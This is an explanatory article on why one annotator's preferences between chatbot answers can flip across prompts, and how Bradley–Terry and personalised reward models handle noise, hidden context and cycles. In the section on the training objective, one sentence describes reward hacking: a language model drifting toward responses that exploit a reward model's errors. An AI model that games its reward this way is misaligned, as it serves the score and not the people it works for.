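# When the same annotator's preferences change with the prompt, and what this means for reward models

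## What is a preference reversal, and what does a reward model assume about people?

In feedback on chatbots, a preference reversal is a change in the direction of one person's choices. For example, someone might pick the shorter of two answers to a question, but pick the longer one on another day or for another question. Developers train language models on large collections of such choices, so they need to know whether a reversal is an error in the data or a sensible response to a different question. Psychologists use the term more narrowly. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether feedback reflects real preferences, describes the older usage from 1971 work, in which a person picks A over B in a direct choice but rates B higher on a numerical scale.

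The choices of an invented annotator, Ruth, make the different kinds of reversal easier to tell apart. When the prompt (the question or instruction given to the chatbot) is about how many millilitres there are in a US cup, she prefers just the number to a paragraph about measuring systems. When it is about what a raised ferritin level in a blood test means, she prefers five paragraphs to two sentences. For a four-day travel plan, she picks the response that starts with questions about her budget and companions. For a code error message, she picks the response that gives the fix immediately over one with a question about which software version she has. The responses differ in length and in whether they include a question for the user, and Ruth's preference on each of these attributes reverses between prompts.

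### From comparisons to a trained language model

An annotator is anyone whose judgments of responses are recorded as feedback. Some are paid workers, and others are users who judge answers to their own prompts. The usual task is a pairwise comparison, in which the annotator reads one prompt and two responses and says which response is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook by Lambert, describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic with an eight-point scale that has no middle, so annotators must favor one response, and the public Arena site, which lets people declare a tie. Developers commonly reduce such grades to a record of which response won. The winner is labeled "chosen", which means only that the annotator found it better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong.

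Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three training stages in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and comparisons enter in the second. In the first, developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good answers written by people. Such answers are expensive, and qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct example to copy. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, so developers next collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers often build it by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs the score.

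In the third stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where π is the language model under training, r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and the second term measures how far π has moved from its starting point π_ref. The constant τ sets the price of moving. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a language model that chases the score too hard can drift towards responses that exploit its errors (reward hacking).

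Some developers skip the middle stage and use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model straight from the pairs without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues point out that this method still relies on the same assumptions, that each response has one hidden score and that choices depend on scores through the formula below.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Nobody observes a score. Annotators supply choices, and a rule has to connect the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which makes the probability of choosing response A over response B depend on nothing but the difference between their scores:

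$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives the bare figure for the US cup a score of 2 and the paragraph a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the probability that an annotator picks the bare figure is σ(1) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 per cent.

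Training uses the formula in reverse, inferring scores from recorded choices. Lambert derives the loss for each choice as −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one), and the training algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small. With the scores above, a record that says "bare figure" has a loss of 0.31, and a record that says "paragraph" has a loss of 1.31. Training on the second record moves the two scores closer together. If 73 of 100 records for this comparison favour the bare figure, the difference that fits them best is very close to 1. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

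That 73 per cent could describe one person or a group, and the fitted scores would be the same. It may describe Ruth, who would pick the bare figure about 73 times in 100 if she were given the same comparison repeatedly. Two independent answers from her would then differ with probability 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 39 per cent. Or it may describe a group of 100 people in which 73 always want the bare figure and 27 always want the paragraph, so nobody's answer ever changes.

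*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models each annotator as having their own reward function and choosing noisily according to it. An annotator is drawn at random for each comparison, so each label reflects both who answered and how that person happened to choose that time. Collecting more labels of this kind does not separate the two sources of variation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices from a mixed population do not reveal the distribution of preferences, and that recovering it would require annotators to rank three or more responses.

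The formula does allow for Ruth's change between prompts. The score depends on the prompt x, so a reward model can score the short answer higher for the US cup and the long one higher for ferritin. But the formula has no term for Ruth herself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects as an assumption. Liu and colleagues call the same assumption homogeneous feedback, meaning that the same preference mechanism produces every choice, whoever the annotator is.

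### What a personalised reward model adds

A personalised reward model's score depends on the user as well as the prompt and response. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write it as r(x, y, u), where u is the user. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), user A prefers a formal response and user B a casual one to the same prompt. A shared reward model fits both by giving the two responses nearly equal scores, which serves neither user. A personalised model can give each response a different score for each user.

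One person seldom supplies enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, so builders share most of the machinery between users. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give the form that a method called LoRe uses:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top}\, V\, w_u$$

Here e(x, y) is a long list of numbers that summarises the prompt and the response together (4,096 numbers in their implementation). The matrix V picks out a handful of directions in that list, the same for all users, along which responses can be better or worse. Only the short list of weights w_u, which sets how much each direction counts, differs between users. Eldagla and colleagues split the weights further into a population average and a deviation for each user, w_u = w̄ + δ_u, so that what personalisation contributed can be measured by setting every deviation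 to zero. They also let weights go negative, so a direction that raises the reward for one user can lower it for another.

A reward model of this kind is a fixed-profile model. It represents each person by one set of weights, or in other designs by one written description, and uses it for every prompt. Ruth's w_u is the same for the cup prompt and the ferritin prompt, so any change in her ranking must come from e(x, y).

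A simpler extension keeps one reward for everyone and gives each annotator a reliability number β, which multiplies the score difference. When the scores differ by 1, an annotator with a β of 3 picks the higher-scoring response about 95 per cent of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 picks it about 62 per cent of the time. Annotators are then assumed to share the same preferences and to differ only in how consistently they choose. Liu and colleagues object that one β per person is too rigid, because the same annotator may be much more reliable on some types of prompt than on others.

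*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes several ways to use a personalised reward model. A developer can train a separate language model for each user, or only a small user-specific add-on to a shared one. The developer can also skip further training and use the reward model's scores to steer the shared model as it writes, or have the shared model write several answers and pick the one that scores highest for that user.

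### Two kinds of reversal, and disagreement

Give Ruth a colleague, Anders, as invented as she is. Three patterns can now look alike in a table of choices.

| Pattern | Who chooses | What they compare | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat reversal | One person, twice | The same two responses to the same prompt | Ruth picks the bare figure on Monday and the paragraph on Thursday |
| Cross-prompt reversal | One person, once per prompt | Responses to different prompts that differ on the same attribute | Ruth picks the short answer for the cup and the long one for ferritin |
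| Disagreement | Two people | The same two responses to the same prompt | Ruth picks the bare figure, Anders the paragraph |

In a repeat reversal, Ruth gives two incompatible answers to the same question. She may have misread a response on Monday, or found the two responses about equally good and picked one because the page required a choice. She may also have changed her mind, or wanted something on Thursday that she had not wanted on Monday. Test–retest agreement, the share of comparisons on which a person answers the same way the second time, does not distinguish between these causes.

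Her cross-prompt reversal contains no such conflict. She answered two questions once each, and the answers look opposed only to an observer who sorts responses by length. She may have used the same criterion both times, choosing the response that told her what she needed to know and no more. Xie and colleagues treat it as ordinary for a user's preferred style of response to change with the context of the interaction.

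Still, one cross-prompt reversal is weak evidence that Ruth's taste depends on the prompt. An annotator who favours the shorter response with probability 0.73 on every prompt will pick opposite lengths on any two prompts 39 per cent of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. A contextual preference is one that recurs when the context does, as when Ruth picks the shorter response for the cup, and again for ounces and for miles. Label noise is variation that carries no information about what she wants.

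Two people can disagree without either of them changing their mind. Ruth and Anders, for example, could each give the same answer for years. Their disagreement becomes confusing only when the record doesn't include who gave each answer.

### What a dataset has to record

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual row of a preference dataset as a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Suppose that a project collects one such row for each comparison. The file records Ruth's choice on Monday, but nobody asked her again on Thursday, so her repeat reversal isn't in the data and no analysis of the file can recover it. This is true however large the dataset is.

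Now suppose the project collected some comparisons twice but stored no annotator identities. Two rows for the cup favour opposite answers, but Ruth may have made both choices, or Ruth one and Anders the other. The cross-prompt reversal can't be identified either, because a row that favours the short answer on cups and a row that favours the long answer on ferritin might come from two people, one who always likes brevity and one who never does. Without identities, a dataset can show that choices vary but not that either kind of reversal occurred.

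A dataset can show cross-prompt reversals if each row identifies the annotator and each annotator judges enough prompts on which the responses differ in the same way. Eldagla and colleagues use two datasets that label choices by user: PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, with 15,000 participants from five. To show repeat reversals, a dataset must identify the annotator and include the same person's repeated judgments of the same comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used feedback datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

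Even a dataset with annotator identities and repeats leaves out most of Ruth's circumstances. If she wanted the long ferritin answer because she was seeing her doctor the next morning, that reason is hidden context, which is anything that influenced the choice but that nobody recorded.

These are project design choices. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists them among the decisions developers must make (how many annotators to use, what instructions to give them, whether to preserve disagreement or average it out). It finds that these decisions differ widely across existing projects, and that technical reports often give the reasons only partly or not at all.

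### The measurement assumption

The formula rests on an assumption about people, which Ghafouri and colleagues call the implicit measurement model. It holds that each person has a stable preference between the two responses and that the task captures it. As they state it, the assumption also includes the idea that pooling many annotators recovers the true signal where they disagree. They expect the assumption to hold well enough where one response is clearly better than the other.

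Each part can fail separately. Ruth might have no preference between two polite greetings and pick one because the interface doesn't allow ties. Or she might have a preference that the task fails to measure, because the instructions ask for the more "helpful" response and she takes that to mean informative, while the project's designers meant something the user can act on. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that asking again would not expose this second failure, because an annotator who always reads the word the same way will consistently answer a different question from the one intended.

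"Holds still" can mean two things, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that Ruth, given the same comparison in the same circumstances, would make the same choice apart from chance slips. The stronger claim is that her taste for short answers stays the same across prompts. A repeat reversal counts against the weaker claim, unless it was a slip or her circumstances had changed. A cross-prompt reversal counts against only the stronger claim, and disagreement with Anders counts against neither.

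Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, distinguishes less sharply between the two claims. He argues that fitting a single score relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising one utility function. He thinks almost none of the conditions hold for human feedback, partly because preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. Drift is a problem for a score that a developer fits once and uses for months, but dependence on context need not be. Ruth's four choices break none of the axioms, because she never had to choose between an answer about cups and an answer about ferritin.

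The weaker claim matters more for a personalised reward model than for a shared one. Ruth's chance slips make up a much larger share of the evidence in her own profile than in a shared model, where they are a few rows among those of thousands of other people. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether individual annotators have stable preferences before fitting rewards to them.

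## Can one utility per person account for choices that flip between prompts?

One utility per person can account for these choices if the utility can depend on the prompt. A person's utility is the score r in the Bradley–Terry formula, fitted to that person's choices alone. Ruth wants a short answer about the US cup and a long one about ferritin, and whether one utility can fit both choices depends on the score's inputs. "One utility per person" can mean any of three assumptions, some much stronger than others.

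| Assumption | Formula | Can it fit Ruth's reversal on length? |
|---|---|---|
| Response-only weights | r_u(y) = w_u · φ(y) | No |
| Joint-feature weights | r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) | Yes, if the features combine prompt and response in the right way |
| Unrestricted score | r_u(x, y), any function | Always |

In these formulas, φ is a list of numbers (features) that describes a response, or a prompt and response together, and w_u is person u's list of weights. The score is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The results about Ruth and Anders follow from the formulas and are not evidence about real annotators.

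### Response-only weights

Suppose the two responses to each prompt differ only in length. Let shortness be 1 for the short response and 0 for the long one, and let w be Ruth's weight on shortness. The short response then scores w higher than the long one on every prompt. If w is positive, Ruth is more likely to choose the short response, and her probability of choosing it is the same for the cup and ferritin prompts. So if she consistently prefers the short response on one prompt and the long response on the other, that contradicts the assumption. A single pair of opposite choices doesn't, because one of them could be a chance slip.

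Training gives no warning of the contradiction. Suppose Ruth judges one such pair on each of ten prompts and picks the short response on six. The average loss is

$$L(w) = -\big[\,0.6 \ln \sigma(w) + 0.4 \ln \sigma(-w)\,\big]$$

which is smallest when σ(w) = 0.6, so w = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The loss at that weight is 0.673 nats per choice (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Guessing 50 per cent every time has a loss of 0.693, so the fitted weight is barely an improvement. For comparison, a score that favoured Ruth's choice by 3 on all ten prompts would have a loss of 0.049.

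A language model that follows the fitted weight writes the short answer every time and is wrong on four prompts out of ten. No other weight does better, because with a negative weight the model is wrong on six. More data only makes the developer much surer of a mild taste for brevity that Ruth doesn't have on any prompt. The standard error of the weight falls from about 0.65 with ten comparisons to about 0.065 with a thousand in the same proportions.

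Fixed response-only weights can still produce a reversal on length if the responses differ in another way on only one of the prompts. If the long ferritin answer also tells Ruth what to do next, and she gives that a weight of 2 against 1 for shortness, the long answer wins by 1. The paragraph about measuring systems doesn't tell her what to do next, so the short answer wins for the cup. To rule out fixed weights, an analyst has to check that the responses differ in the same way on both prompts.

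Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested a personalised reward model on simulated raters. They computed 13 features of each prompt and response and gave every rater a fixed like (+1) or dislike (−1) for each. Some features, such as length, depend on the response alone, and others, such as the number of synonyms of words in the prompt, depend on both. After ten comparisons from a new rater, the model predicted that rater's other choices about 70 per cent of the time. This is decent evidence that the model can learn a stable taste from few examples. It doesn't show how well the model would predict Ruth's choices, because the simulated raters' tastes never changed with the prompt.

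*FaST* (2025) comes close to using response-only weights, with human-readable features. A small language model scores each response on questions such as how much humour it contains, and the user's reward model is trained on those scores. The scoring model also takes the context as input, so the same joke could score differently in two conversations, even though the question about humour stays the same.

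### Joint-feature weights

LoRe's features depend on the prompt as well as the response. Barreto and colleagues use the same form, as does *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), and in both a neural network learns the features. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) notes that one person's judgments may shift with new contexts and goals, and then describes each type of person by a single fixed vector. These are consistent as long as the features account for the shifts.

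To account for a reversal, a feature has to combine the topic with something that differs between the responses. A feature that records only the topic has the same value for both responses, so it cancels out of the score difference.

Suppose Ruth wants short answers about code and long ones about health, and Anders wants the opposite. Two features are enough to describe these preferences. "Code shortness" is 1 for a short answer to a coding prompt and 0 otherwise, and "health shortness" is defined the same way for health prompts.

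| User | Weight on code shortness | Weight on health shortness |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +2 | −2 |
| Anders | −2 | +2 |

Each of them picks the length they prefer with probability σ(2), about 88 per cent, on either topic, and neither person's weights ever change.

Ruth and Anders could even share a single direction, code shortness minus health shortness, with weights of +2 and −2 respectively. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it needs both this direction and its negative. On simulated users with opposed tastes, Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe with one direction predicted 51 per cent of held-out choices, which is chance, while their version with signed weights predicted 89 per cent. With two directions, LoRe matched the signed version.

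The weights are also harder to interpret than they look in the table. If we replace the two features with "shortness on any topic" and the contrast between code and health, Ruth's weights become 0 and +2, but every score difference stays the same. The zero on general shortness would make her look indifferent to length, although she cares about it on every prompt. Eldagla and colleagues point out that any such change of axes leaves the predictions unchanged, so individual directions have no fixed meaning.

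Each combination of context and feature added to the model needs comparisons made in that context. On a coding prompt, health shortness is 0 for both responses, so the probability of Ruth's choice doesn't depend on her health weight, and even a thousand coding comparisons wouldn't change the estimate of that weight. The same happens in the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, where what is known about a user's weights is a sum over the comparisons so far plus a constant from a penalty on large weights. If no comparison gives information about a direction, only the penalty affects the weight in that direction, pulling it to zero and the prediction to 50 per cent.

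With five attributes and eight kinds of prompt, a separate weight for each combination means 40 weights per person instead of five. Shenfeld and colleagues fit a new user's weights using 10 to 20 questions, which would be one to three per kind of prompt.

Learned features can reduce the need by using other people's choices. If everyone in the training data who wants short code answers also wants long health answers, training can find the single contrast direction, and Ruth's coding choices will correctly predict her health choices. But the same model will be wrong about a colleague who wants short answers everywhere, because his coding choices look the same as hers. Telling them apart would require health comparisons from him and from people like him.

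This requires training data in which the same rater answers more than one prompt, which conflicts with another result from Barreto and colleagues. For a fixed number of comparisons, their bound on the gap between training and test error is smallest when every comparison comes from a different rater. Nobody in such a dataset answers twice, so it contains no cross-prompt reversals, and a reward model trained on it could not learn which tastes go together in one person.

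A developer also can't assume that an ordinary reward model already has the right features. Barreto and colleagues took a reward model trained without rater identities and refitted only its last layer for each new simulated rater. The refitted models did about as well as the unpersonalised original.

### An unrestricted score

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states the Bradley–Terry assumption in its loosest form, which puts no restriction on the function r(x, y). Four scores are enough to account for Ruth's two choices. The short cup answer can score 2 and the long one 0, while the short ferritin answer scores 0 and the long one 2. She never has to choose between answers on different topics, so her choices don't constrain how one pair of scores relates to the other.

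If each prompt comes with only one pair of responses, a function of this kind can match any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so no reversal between prompts can be evidence against it. It also predicts nothing about a prompt that Ruth has not seen unless it is restricted in some way, such as to a short list of features. Joint-feature weights get closer to an unrestricted score as the list grows, and Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features their model may turn into a separate reward model for each rater.

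The assumption can fail once there are three responses to the same prompt. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that a score exists within one context exactly when the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which under Bradley–Terry is the difference between the two responses' scores. If Ruth picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, both log odds are about 1, so the log odds of A over C must be about 2, which is a probability of 88 per cent. If she picks A over C only 60 per cent of the time, no set of scores fits all three probabilities exactly.

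### When the prompt stays the same and the circumstances change

A function of only the prompt and response can't take Ruth's appointment with her doctor into account. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) treat a prompt as only a partial description of what the user intends. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment basic if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances and non-basic otherwise. Many choices between chatbot answers are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the reader is a doctor.

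Suppose Ruth compares the same two ferritin answers on many occasions. With probability 0.6 she has an appointment coming up, and the long answer scores 2 higher for her. With probability 0.4 she is in a hurry, and it scores 2 lower. The dataset records neither circumstance. Her overall probability of picking the long answer is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-2) = 0.6(0.881) + 0.4(0.119) = 0.576$$

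Bradley–Terry turns that into a score difference of ln(0.576/0.424), or 0.31. The fitted model describes someone who slightly prefers the long answer, which is not true of Ruth on any occasion. If she judged the pair on two independent occasions, her answers would differ 49 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent if her circumstances were the same both times.

The figure of 0.31 also differs from her average utility difference. Pitis and colleagues define the utility of a response to a prompt as its average over the possible intents, which here gives a difference of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. These two numbers have the same sign, but in other cases the signs can differ. If the long answer is better by 1 with probability 0.7 and worse by 3 with probability 0.3, she picks it 52.6 per cent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that implies a slight preference for the long answer, although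 the average difference is −0.2. The logistic curve flattens out, so we can't tell from her choices how much worse the long answer was when she rejected it.

Mixtures like this are familiar from work on groups. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) uses the same kind of weighted sum for two types of user, and the algebra stays the same if the two types are replaced with two circumstances of one user.

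A near-even split may also come from inattention. Xing models the log odds of a choice as the true difference multiplied by an attention factor, plus a default tendency such as a habit of picking the response on the left. A difference of 4 with an attention factor of 0.077 gives 0.31 again. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone can't separate the true difference, the attention factor and the default tendency, however many choices there are.

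Response times might help show whether Ruth is indifferent or has two strong, opposite preferences. In data that Xing analysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. If something similar held for text, Ruth would answer quickly on both days if her preferences were strong, and slowly if she were indifferent. It may not hold, since reading two answers takes much longer than glancing at two bars.

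### Apparent cycles

Changing circumstances can also make a person's sensible preferences look incoherent. Ruth, for example, could be shown three responses to the ferritin prompt: a one-line verdict, an explanation of what ferritin does, and a list of questions for the doctor. She would rank them differently depending on where she is.

| Where Ruth is | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the bus | Verdict | Explanation | Questions |
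| At home in the evening | Explanation | Questions | Verdict |
| In the waiting room | Questions | Verdict | Explanation |

Suppose she chooses the verdict over the explanation on the bus, the explanation over the questions at home, and the questions over the verdict in the waiting room. These choices form a cycle, so no scores for the three responses can reproduce them all. There would have been no cycle if she had made all three comparisons in one place. If she makes each comparison in a place picked at random from the three, her choices form a cycle one time in three.

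Repeating the comparisons does not remove the cycle. If she spends equal time in each place, she prefers the verdict to the explanation two times out of three, and each of the other responses in the cycle beats the next at the same rate. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) give the same arithmetic for a population split equally among the three rankings, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. They prove that, without ties, a score can agree with every majority if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Their cycle comes from pooling people who each have one consistent ranking, whereas Ruth's comes from pooling choices she made in different circumstances. A score that also took her location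 as an input would fit all of her choices.

Some cycles would remain even with that remedy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* traces cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons, which could happen with one person in a single sitting. A cycle in the data doesn't show which explanation is right.

Hidden circumstances can also distort a fitted ranking when there is no cycle. Suppose Ruth is in a hurry 60 per cent of the time and ranks the verdict first, but ranks it last the other 40 per cent. Overall, she picks the explanation over the questions 88 per cent of the time. In 100 comparisons of each pair, the verdict beats both of its rivals by 60 to 40. Yet Bradley–Terry ranks the explanation first, because it has 128 total wins to the verdict's 120. Pitis and colleagues cite a theorem that standard training pools hidden contexts by a rule of this kind, the Borda count. Xing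 obtains the same reversal from uneven attention.

There is little evidence of cycles in real feedback. Xing tested 15,001 votes from the Arena site on 74 pairs of language models. The part of the log odds that no score can represent was 4.2 per cent of the total, while sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5 per cent on average. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, and the p-value rose to 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also come from many people and prompts, so they don't show that any one voter has cyclic preferences.

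Adding features would not help a reward model represent a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that systems which score several qualities and add them up still give each response a single number, and if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. A model that takes two responses together and predicts which one wins can represent a cycle, but the number of comparisons needed to rank a set of candidates this way grows with the square of the set's size.

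Liu, Long and colleagues study Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on such pairwise predictions, in which two language models compete to write the response that people would prefer. For Ruth's three responses, its solution is to give each one a third of the time. She would get the response she wanted only as often as the one she liked least, because the model still has no information about where she is.

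## How can noise be told apart from a preference that depends on context?

To tell noise from a contextual preference, we need to know how often annotators change their choice when they see the same comparison again. Ruth's opposite choices about the cup and ferritin are weak evidence that her taste depends on the prompt if she reverses herself on a third of repeated comparisons, and much stronger evidence if she almost never does.

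### Repeating the same comparison

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study of chatbots that keep notes about their users, includes a small retest. Participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, a language model wrote one answer with access to notes about the person and the other without. Participants chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75, or 68.0 per cent.

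Suppose each person has a stable preference in every pair, and call a choice an error if it goes against that preference. If errors are independent and equally likely every time, with probability e, two choices agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.68$$

This simplifies to e² − e + 0.16 = 0, so e = 0.20, and one choice in five would be an error. (The other solution, 0.80, would mean that people usually choose the response they like less.)

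| First answer | Same response preferred on the repeat | Agreement | Error rate under these assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% |

At an error rate of 20 per cent, a stable preference often looks unstable. If Ruth prefers the short answer for both the cup question and a question about ounces, her two choices will still be opposite with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If her preference really does reverse between the cup question and the ferritin question, her choices will be opposite with probability 0.68. One pair of opposite choices therefore only about doubles the odds that her preference differs between the two prompts.

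The error rate also limits how well anyone can predict Ruth's choices. A model that knew her stable preferences would match her recorded choice whenever that choice was right, so the limit is 80 per cent rather than 68 per cent. The researchers compare their reward model's accuracy with the 73.9 per cent agreement on strong preferences, but under these assumptions a perfect model could reach about 85 per cent.

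These figures are rough. With 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 57 to 77 per cent, which puts e between 13 and 32 per cent. The real range is wider, because the comparisons came from only ten people. The 15-point gap between "much better" and "slightly better" is in the expected direction, but its standard error is about 11 points, so it could be chance. The researchers still treated it as a reason to test their models only on the "much better" choices.

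The 32 per cent of repeats that did not match are hard to interpret because some may have been ties rather than reversals. None of the 75 first answers was a tie, but a second answer of "about the same" counts as a mismatch. Participants gave that answer in 148 of the study's 821 comparisons (18 per cent). If they did so equally often on the repeats, 13 or 14 of the 24 mismatches would be ties and only 10 or 11 would be reversals. Excluding the ties, agreement would be about 83 per cent and e about 9 per cent.

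Comparisons also differ in difficulty. If people never erred on 36 per cent of the pairs and had no preference on the other 64 per cent, they would agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68). Their average error rate would be 32 per cent, counting a coin flip as wrong half the time. Any mixture of easy and hard pairs that produces this level of agreement gives an average error rate between 20 and 32 per cent, so the simple calculation's 20 per cent is the lowest possible figure. Ordinary pairs may be harder than those in the study, because the researchers used a language model to screen each participant's candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to the notes.

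Errors may not be independent either. Someone who remembers their earlier choice, or who always favours the response on the left when the responses keep their sides, will agree with themselves more often than their preferences warrant. Some reversals may instead be real changes in preference. For example, one published query asks when to set aside time for a presentation due the next day, and a person may want something different from the answer when more time has passed since the deadline.

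### Contradictions in existing ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets that other researchers had collected. The datasets cover far more than ten people but contain few exact repeats. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), English-speaking annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, without seeing responses.

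Ghafouri and colleagues represented the meaning of each prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They paired prompts that the same person had rated and whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 pairs (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms.

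The PRISM method matches prompts but doesn't require the responses to match, so neither percentage is a rate of self-contradiction. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the person may just have liked one answer better than the other.

The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that one prompt was worse than the other in four of these pairs. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" are cases where an annotator rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected. (The main text defines a consistent rating differently, but the average difference of 22.7 points on the school pair would be impossible under that definition.)

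The other three pairs are more informative, because Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. The same annotator's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But the first wording had a higher average across all annotators, 79.6 against 64.7. Random slips would not move a whole group's ratings in one direction, so the wording must have mattered. It is debatable whether it should have, since one prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output.

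Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded prompts. Two of them (about 13 per cent) gave scores at least 15 points apart on equivalent prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the reported average shift of 17.7 points per pair, because nearly everyone else's scores would have had to shift by almost 15 points in the same direction.

### The 44 identical cases

The closest thing to a retest in this work is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which the same person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues coded each case for content type, response quality, score pattern, number of competing criteria and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference, then sorted the cases into four categories.

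| Category | Cases | Reason for the classification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The content gives no basis for a preference | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | Reasonable criteria favour different scores | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | The person seems to have misread the response or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
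| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | The person seems to have a real view that is not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The term "non-attitude" comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost unrelated. He concluded that these people had no opinion to report. The term fits the greeting's ratings well, because it is hard to think of a preference that would put the same "Hi there!" at both ends of the scale.

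However, the 57 per cent is a share of contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues included a case only if its scores differed by at least 15 points, and they don't report how often identical responses received closer scores. People contradicted themselves in 73 per cent of repeated pairs if there were 60 in total, but in 4.4 per cent if there were 1,000. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that, because they selected cases this way, they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are. The cases also overlap, since three scores for one greeting make three pairs.

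The sorting was also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case as a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine a preference about that kind of content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, and the researchers present the strong link between content and category as support for their scheme. They say that content type did not mechanically determine the category and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

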